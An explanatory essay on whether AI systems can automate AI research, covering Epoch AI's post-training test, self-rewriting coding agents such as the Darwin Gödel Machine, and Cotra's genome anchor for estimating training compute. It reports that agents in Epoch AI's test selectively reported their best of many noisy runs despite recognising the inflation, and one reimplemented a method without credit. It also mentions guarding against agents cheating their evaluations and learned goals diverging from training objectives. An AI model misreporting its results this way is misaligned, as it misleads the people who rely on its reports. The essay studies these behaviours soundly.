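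The comparison favoured the language model in one respect, since its algorithms used learning rates tuned separately for each environment. Goldie and colleagues also ran each search only once. o3-mini is now an old model, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve improved as its language models improved, so a current model would probably handle more inputs.

### Epoch AI's test

In the studies above, people chose which part of the algorithm to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which AI agents had to do the whole job, from having the idea to running the experiments. The agents had to invent a technique for post-training, which improves a language model after it has learned to predict text.

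The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-designed method published in January 2026. Reinforcement learning for language models usually gives each attempt at a problem a single score. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that many tasks provide much more information, such as the error message from a crashed program. SDPO uses the model as its own teacher to turn this text into a detailed training signal.

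Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each and a strong existing method to improve on. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar running times it achieved 15%, and that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

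Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, so random variation looked like progress. If such runs vary by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. The models' transcripts show that they had recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

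Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Giving Fable 5 the text of the paper didn't close the gap either. A lack of ideas therefore can't fully explain the gap, since the agents also had trouble implementing an idea they already had.

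### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful searches used scores that were hard to inflate. Li and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly, and their algorithms involved no randomness, so a candidate got the same score every time it ran. DiscoRL pooled the results of hundreds of agents. In Epoch AI's test, however, each result came from a noisy training run, and the agents chose which runs to report while trying to look successful. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly notes that agents are making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, which is not the case for much of AI research.

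The number of attempts matters too. At 100 hours per candidate, the amount AlphaEvolve can use, 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for 30 candidates. The 2021 search for loss functions tried tens of thousands, which was possible only because an agent can learn to balance a pole very quickly. Language models can succeed with tens of attempts, as Goldie and colleagues found, but mainly when a small change to a good algorithm is enough. A strong starting point wasn't enough for the agents in Epoch AI's test, perhaps because people had already found most of the easy improvements to it.

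Before the successful searches began, people had also narrowed the problem by deciding what information the new rule could use and which parts could change. This makes a search much easier but rules out some discoveries. SDPO's main advance was to learn from text that other methods ignored. A search over loss functions whose only input is a single score per attempt could never find it. Epoch AI's agents were free to use that text, but they had to work out for themselves that it was worth using.

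Choosing the score and limits of a search can take longer than running it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months refining their goals because they discovered hidden constraints only after seeing the results. In Li and colleagues' study, people also decided which parts of the evolved algorithm to keep.

Epoch AI's choice of SDPO sets a high standard, because SDPO is a human success picked after the fact and most human research projects don't produce anything as good. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same 3,000 GPU-hours and the same starting method. The test also covers only one invention. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

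Even so, the best human inventions seem to differ in kind from what automated search usually finds. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares an example of each. The AI system TTT-Discover made a piece of code from the protein-structure program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best human programmers, but better executed. Muon, a human invention, introduced a new way of updating weights and cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21% in a public speed contest. That contest also had a clear automatic score, so having such a score doesn't alone explain why people found Muon first.

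Language-model agents now help choose what to search for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes projects in which AI systems propose and test their own ideas, although people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

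## Could an automated process produce general intelligence as evolution did?

AlphaEvolve and DiscoRL search for better learning algorithms, but people choose the tasks on which the search scores its candidates. In natural evolution, new problems kept appearing along with new solutions without anyone choosing them, because each new species created opportunities for others, as gazelles did for cheetahs and cheetahs did for the microbes inside them. In 2019 Clune proposed automating the creation of tasks too. An AI-generating algorithm would start from a few simple ingredients and find everything else needed for general AI, by which he means AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter.

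### Clune's proposal

The proposal has three "pillars":

1. A search for network architectures, meaning the layout of a network's layers and connections.
2. A search for learning algorithms, including the kinds that MAML and RL² produce.
3. Automatic creation of the environments and training data from which agents learn.

Clune contrasts this with the "manual path", which most machine learning researchers were following in 2019. On that path, people first discover the parts of intelligence one at a time, then fit them together. Clune's partial list of candidate parts includes dozens, among them attention, memory and planning. A part may work well with some of the others but not with the rest, and faults would be hard to find in a machine made of dozens of opaque modules. Clune compares the job to the Apollo programme and notes that science mostly rewards small teams that publish often.

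Clune expected the automated path to win mainly because learned systems tend to replace hand-made ones. Researchers used to design the edge and texture detectors in vision systems by hand, but from about 2012, networks that learned their own detectors performed better. The automated path can also use extra computation as soon as it becomes available, and it is the only approach that has already worked, since evolution produced the human mind.

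That last argument shows that such a process is possible, but not that researchers will have enough computation to run it. Clune acknowledged that the necessary computation might not exist before the manual path succeeded, and was highly uncertain about which path would be faster. The proposal relies on a prediction that researchers will work out what environments contributed to evolution, and so save orders of magnitude of computation. Clune did not estimate how much computation would still be needed.

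Today's leading models don't fit either path neatly. People designed the transformer and the rule that trains it, but they didn't have to assemble dozens of modules, because one large network learned many abilities from text people wrote. Clune foresaw that a few parts might be enough and argued that this would validate the AI-generating approach. That seems too generous, because although a general learner replaced many hand-made parts, no outer loop discovered its architecture or learning algorithm, and no automated process created the world it learned about.

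### Why environments are the hard part

Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and least studied. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. But the environment stays the same, so an agent that only plays Go will not learn to drive.

Clune expects that rewarding environments for increasing general intelligence would fail, even with a good measure of it. Selecting bacteria by their scores on an IQ test would be useless because they would all score zero. Similarly, every incomplete genome in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation had the same fitness without learning. Once scores differ, the search can still get stuck on a solution that is slightly better than its neighbours and can't be improved without first getting worse.

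Inventions often come from work with a different purpose. The microwave oven grew out of radar, and a programme that rewarded engineers for heating food ever faster would probably not have produced radar. Researchers call such intermediate results stepping stones. Nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter, so an open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a final goal, has to preserve many of them.

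Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed that a search rewarding only new behaviour can solve problems on which a goal-directed search gets stuck. But novelty alone doesn't make a solution good, so later "quality diversity" algorithms keep the best example of each kind. A search for robot bodies might keep the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, fat one. If a change to the tall robot produces a short, fat one that is faster than the one already kept, the new robot replaces it.

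### POET and its successors

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Clune and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to environments. Each environment is an obstacle course, and a short list of numbers sets features such as the width of its gaps and the height of its tree stumps. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls a simulated robot and tries to cross the course as fast as possible. Clune describes the procedure:

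1. Train one agent on an easy course until it does well enough.
2. Copy the course and change it slightly.
3. Test the current agents on the new course. Discard the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any of them.
4. Give the new course a copy of the agent that did best on it, and train that copy there. The other agents continue training on their own courses.
5. Periodically create more courses from any that an agent has mastered, and let agents move to courses where they do better than the current occupant.

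The transfers in step 5 matter because agents often settle into a poor way of crossing their own course and may never find a better one. An agent from another course may bring a skill that leads to much higher scores. Training on a course that looks irrelevant can therefore be the best way to learn a hard one.

POET's outer loop changes the problems while the learning rule stays the same. Unlike in evolution, a copied agent keeps everything it has learned. This Lamarckian inheritance worked well for Fernando and colleagues' simulated cheetahs when each task was only slightly harder than the one before. POET is designed to make its problems harder in similarly small steps.

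POET can only create environments that its numbers can describe, so it could never invent a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. Clune concedes that its world was too simple to produce great diversity. One attempt to remove this limit was the Generative Teaching Network, a neural network that creates training data for another network. In a test on handwritten digits, the student network learned four times faster from the generated images than from real ones, even though people couldn't recognise the generated images as digits. But the test had a fixed goal, so it didn't show that the method could keep inventing useful problems.

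Computer code can describe a much wider range of environments. OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a language model to write new environments as programs and to select the ones people are likely to find interesting. The Adaptive Agent's curriculum in XLand filters tasks by difficulty, much as POET does.

Clune left open what an environment generator should aim for, but suggested rewarding environments in which agents make progress and in which agents trained in earlier environments learn faster than beginners. Neither condition ensures that the problems are relevant to people. A language model trained on human writing can be used to select relevant problems, which partly answers Clune's question, but it may also steer the search away from stepping stones that people would find dull. None of these systems has come close to producing general intelligence.

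### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that agents in systems like OMNI-EPIC don't rewrite the machinery that improves them. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would, the Gödel machine. It would change its own code only after proving that the change would help, but such proofs are impossible in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing and added an archive of stepping stones.

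The system evolves coding agents. An agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which provides its instructions and tools. The model never changes, but the agent can edit the code. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
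4. The system tests the resulting child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n},$$

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as an agent that solves 20% and has none. The search therefore favours strong agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

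Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. They also tested simpler versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
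| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23% | 14% |

The best SWE-bench agent nearly matched the best human-designed open-source agent, which solved 51% of the same tasks. Its new features let it view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file and try again if its solution was empty or changed only the tests. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

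The evidence for self-improvement is weaker than the table suggests. The full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench over two weeks, while the version in which the starting agent made every change cost about $10,000. The 11-point difference may partly reflect the extra spending. The search also chose its best agents by their scores on these tasks, so agents that scored well by luck had an advantage. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks the search hadn't used, the gain was 16.5 points (from 14.2% to 30.7%) instead of 24.

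Improvements found with one language model sometimes also worked with another. The agent evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5% of tasks when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19% for the starting agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot, which ran on o3-mini during testing, lost most of its lead over the starting agent on other models, and was only about one percentage point ahead with either Claude model.

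### The 2026 successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at improving itself. This is plausible for coding, because an agent improves itself by editing its own code. An agent that got better at writing poetry would probably be no better at editing its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this assumption. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that does the task and one that rewrites the program, including itself. They ran each method five times, for 100 iterations, on two kinds of task outside coding. The scores below are medians on new tasks:

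| Task | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a conference accepted a paper | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Design a reward that teaches a robot a movement | 0.06 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The differences between the last two columns were not statistically significant, so hyperagents matched human customisation but did not clearly beat it. The zeros are also misleading. The starting agent scored 0 on papers because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from fixing that. Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot coding benchmark, a gain similar to the original system's.

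A third task, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, gave better evidence that the rewriting part had improved. Zhang and colleagues took rewriting parts that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze them, and gave them 50 iterations to build a marker from the original starting agent. The resulting markers reached a score of 0.62, while those built by the unevolved rewriting part stayed at 0. The evolved versions tracked results across iterations and kept notes on what had worked, which would help with almost any task.

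This advantage did not clearly last. When hyperagents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 iterations, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, which again was not a significant difference. Earlier experience seems to have sped up progress without raising the final score much. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

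Few studies test the improver as directly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of systems that their creators described as self-improving. Only 22% checked the results of two or more complete runs. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four compared earlier and later improvers from the same starting point with the same budget. The mathematics test in *Hyperagents* comes close to this design, but it matched the number of iterations and not necessarily the money spent. Chen and colleagues also describe a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

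Other successors change how the search uses its archive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by a measure of whole family lines, since useful ancestors may score badly themselves. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which choose two parents at a time and pool their experience. AIDE², an AI research agent, edited its own code in a loop for eight days and kept only the revisions that passed hidden tests. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves open whether such gains keep compounding.

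### What stays fixed

Hyperagents can't change the tests, the tasks, the number of iterations or the underlying language model, and in the main experiments they couldn't change how the system picks parents either. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed partly to prevent agents from cheating on their evaluations.

The most important limit is probably that the model is fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a model with frozen weights plausibly has a ceiling that no surrounding code can raise, so unlimited improvement would require changing the weights or the architecture, along with the evaluation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised its Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly above the score that the whole search had reached with o3-mini. The outer loop improved how agents used the model, but most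 of their ability came from the model's training, which the loop couldn't change.

### Is evolution's computation out of reach?

The main objection to AI-generating algorithms is that natural evolution used far more computation than anyone could reproduce. Since 2019, language models have made it possible to reply that a search can start from existing models instead of from scratch. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score with only 80 new agents because a language model proposed and wrote the changes. Only about half of those agents could still edit code, but random changes to a program would fail far more often.

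This reply works for improving the code around a model, but it concedes part of Clune's claim. A search that starts from a language model inherits what the model learned from human writing, so its success doesn't show that a simple process can produce general intelligence by itself. The $22,000 also excludes the cost of the computation that trained the model.

The objection applies again once the search includes the weights. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for later because training a model takes so much computation. If one training run cost $10 million, testing 80 candidates would cost $800 million. Testing on small models would be cheaper, but a candidate's lead on small models can disappear on a larger one, as ELO's lead over Muon did. A search that can afford only a few full-scale tests needs very good candidates, so it would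 resemble human research more than natural selection. AI agents would have to be good researchers, and those in Epoch AI's 2026 test still fell well short of the best human work.

### Safety and the goals of learners

Clune thought that AI-generating algorithms would be more dangerous than building AI piece by piece. The right combination of ingredients might suddenly start a runaway process, and the researcher responsible might not realise it until afterwards. The resulting system would probably be harder to understand than one people had built by hand. Competition in a simulated world might also favour deception or violence, as it did on Earth, and the agents might suffer. Clune published the proposal anyway, arguing that if this is the fastest path to general AI, someone will probably take it, and society should prepare.

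A learner doesn't necessarily pursue what its outer loop selected for. The usual example is that natural selection favoured genes that left more descendants, but many people use contraception, because evolution gave them desires, such as for sex and food, that led to descendants in ancestral conditions. By analogy, an AI might learn to pursue something that merely went along with high scores during training. The main objection is that evolution could adjust only the genome, using the outcome of whole lives, whereas gradient descent adjusts the trained network itself at every step, towards an objective that developers chose. On this view, training is more like a brain learning from its own rewards, and people do come to want much of what those rewards reinforce. The objection is strong for ordinary training, although a network can still learn a goal that matches the objective only on its training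 data. It is much weaker for an AI-generating algorithm, which could select whole learners by their results, as evolution did.

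## How does the genome anchor estimate the cost of training?

Evolution could change only a small genome, and selection acted on how whole lives turned out. Cotra's genome anchor uses both constraints to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. It assumes that the model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes and goes through years of experience before receiving each useful unit of feedback. Cotra's median estimate for training such a model with 2020 methods is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, or about ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time.

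### The formula

Cotra estimates training computation as a product of three factors:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the number of FLOP that the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. In Epoch AI's example, people read three or four words per second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words, however short that time is.

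*H* is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience the learner needs to get one data point, meaning one informative unit of feedback. A model with *P* parameters needs *KP*^α data points. Cotra took *K* and α from experiments on how the optimal amount of data grows with network size. With α = 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many data points.

The genome anchor bases *F* on the human brain. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra explained that each of the brain's synapses fires about once a second and that one firing is equivalent to roughly 1 to 10 FLOP, which gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra divided this by 10 because a transformative model needn't do everything a brain does, then multiplied it by 100 because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones. The resulting *F* is about 10¹⁶.

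*P* is 7.5 × 10⁸, one parameter for each byte of the genome. Cotra didn't adjust this for the part of the genome unrelated to the brain. If only 1% of the genome is relevant to the brain, *P* falls a hundredfold and the training computation about fortyfold.

### What counts as a data point

Cotra gave Filan several examples of a data point. A language model gets one each time it predicts a word. An agent playing the strategy game StarCraft might get one after a ten-minute match, and a student who works on a math problem for an hour gets one when they check the answer. An animal gets one after several years, when it has or hasn't reproduced.

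A long horizon differs from noisy feedback because the steps of a long task have to happen in order. An image classifier that receives the right answer for only one image in a hundred needs many more images, but it can process them all at the same time. A robot making coffee has to boil the water before it can pour it. Cotra was willing to assume that existing tasks already contain a typical amount of noise, but horizons were getting longer. Agents that played Atari games in 2015 took account of roughly the next 7 seconds, and those that played StarCraft and Dota 2 in 2020, the next 5 to 10 minutes.

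The formula assumes that doubling *H* doubles the computation. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this with an agent that labelled one handwritten digit at each step and received its reward immediately. The training algorithm also credited each reward to earlier actions, over a horizon that they varied from 1 to 256 steps. Because those earlier actions had no effect on the reward, a longer horizon only made the useful signal harder to pick out. The number of steps needed had a fixed part and a part that grew in proportion to the horizon. This supports multiplying by *H* when the horizon is long. But even at one step per second, the genome anchor's horizon is more than 600,000 times longer than the longest in the test.

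The value of α is also uncertain for this kind of training. Hilton and colleagues measured how the best model size grows with training computation. If that size grows as computation to the power *x*, then α = 1/*x* − 1. Their results give values of α from about 0.25 for the digit task to 1.5 for one of the video games, a range that includes Cotra's 0.8. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that such laws don't exist for arbitrary environments. Cotra's formula applies a law measured mostly on language models to learners that take years to produce a result, and no experiment has directly tested whether the law holds for them.

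### Why the horizon is years long

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how much experience ordinary training uses. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals practise for a few years. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. Gradient descent had not become dramatically more efficient in decades, so Cotra doubted that researchers would write a learning rule that good by hand and thought they would have to use meta-learning, with gradient descent as the outer loop.

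To find out which of two similar models learns better, the outer loop has to let both learn something and compare the results. Evolution did this over generations that lasted months or years. Cotra infers that comparing two models could take about as much subjective time, and each trial yields one data point.

For the genome anchor, Cotra gives *H* a log-uniform distribution from 1 to 32 subjective years, with a median of about 5.5 years (1.7 × 10⁸ seconds). Epoch AI notes that feedback about a genome is sparse, so the anchor makes sense only with long horizons, which is why it has no short-horizon version.

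Cotra calls this a "naive" default and lists several ways around it. People can reward a model for steps they expect to help later, as adults praise children for doing homework. A skill learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. Some long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from very few examples. If such methods reduced the horizon from 5.5 years to a day, the estimate would fall by a factor of 2,000.

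### Working the numbers

With one data point per parameter, the estimate is

$$10^{16} \times (1.7 \times 10^{8}) \times (7.5 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{33} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The outer loop then runs 750 million lives of about five years each, or four billion subjective years in total.

Cotra's report uses *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in an example about learning video games. With these values, training a genome-sized model would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ data points, or 29 per parameter, and 3.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This FLOP estimate is 12 times the published median, so *K* = 1,700 was probably not a typical value in Cotra's calculations.

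A reader's comment below Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) supports this, giving the report's median data requirement for a transformative model as 22 trillion data points. Cotra's central estimate for the size of an ordinary neural network of this kind is 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. With α = 0.8, these two numbers imply that *K* is about 58, so a genome-sized model would need 7.3 × 10⁸ data points, or about one per parameter. The published median is about 2.4 per parameter. Cotra combined whole probability distributions to get it, so it doesn't have to equal the product of the middle values.

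For comparison, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a language model makes the best use of its training computation when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Miconi's 70-neuron network needed half a million lives to set about 9,800 inherited numbers, or about 51 lives per number.

| Basis for the number of data points | Data points per parameter | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest assumption | 1 | 1.3 × 10³³ |
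| Cotra's published median | about 2.4 | 3 × 10³³ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio for language models | 20 | 2.6 × 10³⁴ |
| Cotra's video-game constants | 29 | 3.6 × 10³⁴ |
| Miconi's evolved network | 51 | 6.5 × 10³⁴ |

Miconi's ratio is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a tiny system that used evolution instead of gradients. But it is the only ratio in the table that comes from training a learner over whole lives. The estimates differ by a factor of 50, which is small compared with the uncertainty about *P*. Cotra allowed *P* to be about a thousand times larger or smaller, which changes the result by a factor of 250 in either direction.

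Training time is a separate problem. If the outer loop ran a million lives in parallel, 750 million lives would still require 750 successive rounds, or about 4,000 subjective years. A model running a thousand times faster than real time would take four years to complete them. Cotra acknowledges that people could interact with the model for only a tiny part of such a run.

### A model built like a genome

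Cotra describes two ways to interpret the genome anchor. It could mean that, within two to five years of trying, researchers would design an architecture that has only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters but does as much computation as a brain. Or the size of the genome could indicate how much long-horizon data an ordinary, much larger network needs.

Cotra is quite sceptical that researchers could quickly design such a compact architecture. Each parameter would have to take part in about 13 million FLOP per subjective second, compared with Cotra's range of 0.1 to 1,000 for ordinary networks. Models with fewer parameters need less data, so researchers had a strong reason to build compact ones, but they hadn't. To succeed, they would have to learn how the genome directs the growth of a brain or invent something equally good. Gradient descent might also search such a compact space badly, which would raise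 the number of data points needed per parameter.

In the interview with Filan, Cotra said that the compact model could work in two stages, with a small set of parameters specifying a large network that then learns. Filan compared this to HyperNEAT, a method that evolves a small network to generate the weights of a large one, and called it a favourite idea that "almost definitely doesn't work". The g-networks of Shuvaev and colleagues, which did something similar, later worked on small tasks. But they compressed a network 3,500-fold at most, and shrinking Cotra's ordinary transformative network to the size of the genome would take 400,000-fold compression. Their networks also had to perform a task at birth, whereas Cotra's model has to be good at learning. Byrnes makes the more basic objection that the genome doesn't correspond to a model's trained parameters.

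### A limit on long-horizon data

Cotra finds it more plausible that the genome indicates how much there is to learn over long horizons. An ordinary network could learn most of what it needs, such as grammar and facts, from short-horizon data. It would need long-horizon data only for the abilities that evolution selected over whole lives, and the genome's small size suggests that there is little to learn over long horizons. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* similarly proposes splitting up the calculation by training phase, with a separate horizon for each. Predicting text has a horizon of one token, and later training on human feedback arguably has a longer one. This proposal is still untested.

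The split greatly affects the estimate. Suppose the network needs 22 trillion data points. If every one of them took 5.5 subjective years, training would need about 4 × 10³⁷ FLOP. If only 750 million of them, or about one in 30,000, took that long and the rest took a second each, the long ones would need 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP, nearly all of the total, and the short ones would need 2 × 10²⁹.

The estimate's weak point is the step from bytes to examples. The genome's size measures the information that selection accumulated, but the data points are the trials needed to find it, and a single trial may provide much less than a byte.

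Cotra also considered other ways to estimate the amount of long-horizon data. In one, a fixed share of the data has a horizon of one second, the same share of what remains has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. The genome anchor doesn't require guessing this share, but Cotra didn't think it was clearly better than the alternatives.

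### The video-game and mouse tests

Cotra tested the anchor by working out what it would cost to train a much smaller model to do something similar. The task was to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Cotra set *H* to one hour and assumed that the model needed about 10% of the computation of a mouse's brain, or 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. For an ordinary network with 3 × 10⁹ parameters, the formula gives

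$$3600 \times 10^{11} \times 1700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

At Cotra's 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, this would cost about $200 million. The formula printed in the report has 10¹¹ parameters instead of 3 × 10⁹. That would give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a price of about $4 billion, so the report's stated answer depends on the smaller number. Cotra found it unsurprising that no one had built such a model, because it would not be worth $200 million.

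The genome anchor makes the same task much cheaper. Mice have about as many DNA letters as people, so the estimate for a mouse also uses 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. With one data point per parameter, training needs 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP and costs about $2.7 million. (The report gives $2.25 million, but its inputs imply the higher figure.) Companies could easily afford that in 2020, and researchers had tried meta-learning in various ways, but no model could learn a complex new game. Cotra saw this as substantial evidence against both interpretations of the genome anchor.

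The comparison is not entirely fair, because the $200 million estimate assumes about 22 data points per parameter and the $2.7 million estimate assumes one. With *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in both, the genome version costs about $77 million, a third of the price of the ordinary network. Hardly anyone would have spent that much on a model that learns video games.

Cotra's 2022 update partly restores the argument, because it concludes that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as the report had assumed. At that price, the genome version would have cost between $0.3 million and $8 million, depending on the amount of data. The lack of a successful model still counts against the anchor, but how strongly depends on how much data training would require, which no one knows.

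### The weight Cotra gave it

Cotra gave the genome anchor a 10% probability of being the best guide to the minimum computation needed with 2020 methods. The table compares it with the three neural network anchors, which use the same formula but assume an ordinary network with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

| Anchor | Range of *H* | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
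| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |

The remaining 25% was split among an anchor based on a human lifetime, one based on the whole of evolution, and the possibility that all the anchors were too low. Cotra told Filan that the genome anchor falls conceptually between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Researchers would have to search for the baby's learning algorithm, but could do so as efficiently as they train ordinary networks. Cotra lowered the genome anchor's weight because few researchers used two-stage meta-learning and because automated searches for architectures hadn't worked very well.

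The choice of weight has little effect on the overall forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, reports that the forecast hardly changes if the only anchor is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. It attributes most of the forecast's error to algorithmic progress, which made training about 3 times as efficient each year, compared with the roughly 1.3 times Cotra had assumed. Six years of progress would reduce the genome anchor's median from 3 × 10³³ FLOP to about 4 × 10³⁰ at the faster rate, or 6 × 10³² at the slower one. Researchers measured this progress on the kinds of model they were already training, so it might not apply to a genome-like architecture or to training over subjective years.

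### Have later models passed the mouse test?

In the 2022 update, Cotra wrote that success would be a model that trains on a number of video games and then learns to play a new one decently within a few hours. Cotra had not seen anything like this.

Cotra thought two apparent successes didn't count. Language models can pick up a translation task from two examples, but a bilingual person would also understand the task immediately, so the horizon is only as long as it takes to read the examples. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, needed a couple of hours of play to learn basic facts about each game, such as that touching an enemy is fatal. A person would need perhaps 15 to 60 seconds. Training GPT-3 used about as much computation as the least computation-intensive version of the mouse test. GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, but mostly on tasks that take a person less than a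 minute.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent came closer, since it matched people's speed of learning in its simulated world. One version had roughly a third as many parameters as the genome anchor assumes, which shows that a network of about that size can hold a general way of learning, at least for one family of problems. But the agent had no more than six attempts at each task, so this didn't test learning over hours.

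The abilities of today's language models are harder to interpret. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. In November 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. But a time horizon measures how long a task the finished model can do, while *H* measures how much experience it needed in training for each unit of feedback. Astral Codex Ten treats the two as comparable and concludes that models have already outgrown the short-horizon anchor. The opposite conclusion is at least as reasonable. Language models do most of their learning with a horizon of one token, so long tasks may not require equally long horizons in training.

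A large model that learned a new game in a few hours wouldn't confirm the genome anchor either, because the anchor predicts that a small model can learn to do this with little computation. The test is now much cheaper. Cotra expected computation per dollar to double every 2.5 years, and on that trend, with the corrected 2020 price, the training would cost between about $50,000 and $1.5 million in 2026. A university group could afford the lower end of that range, so continued failure would be stronger evidence against the anchor than it was in 2020, if researchers had seriously tried.

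Cotra's view of the anchor's premise has also changed. By 2022, Cotra thought that AI could be transformative just by automating most AI research, and that the first models to do this probably wouldn't need to learn new skills very efficiently. If so, the genome anchor estimates the compute needed to train an ability that transformative AI could initially do without.

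## Is a genome-sized model or an evolved learner the better analogue?

The genome anchor treats the genome as a model's parameters, so it estimates the computation needed to find about 750 million numbers. After reading a draft of Cotra's report, Byrnes replied that this is the wrong comparison because the genome corresponds to the code and settings that start a training run, and the trained parameters correspond to an adult's synapses. Byrnes's comparison better describes how developers build models today. It fits less well after training ends, because an adult brain keeps learning, while the weights of nearly all deployed models stay fixed.

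### The two mappings

| In biology | Genome anchor | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | The model's parameters | The training code and its hyperparameters |
| One lifetime | One training episode, such as one play of a game | One complete training run |
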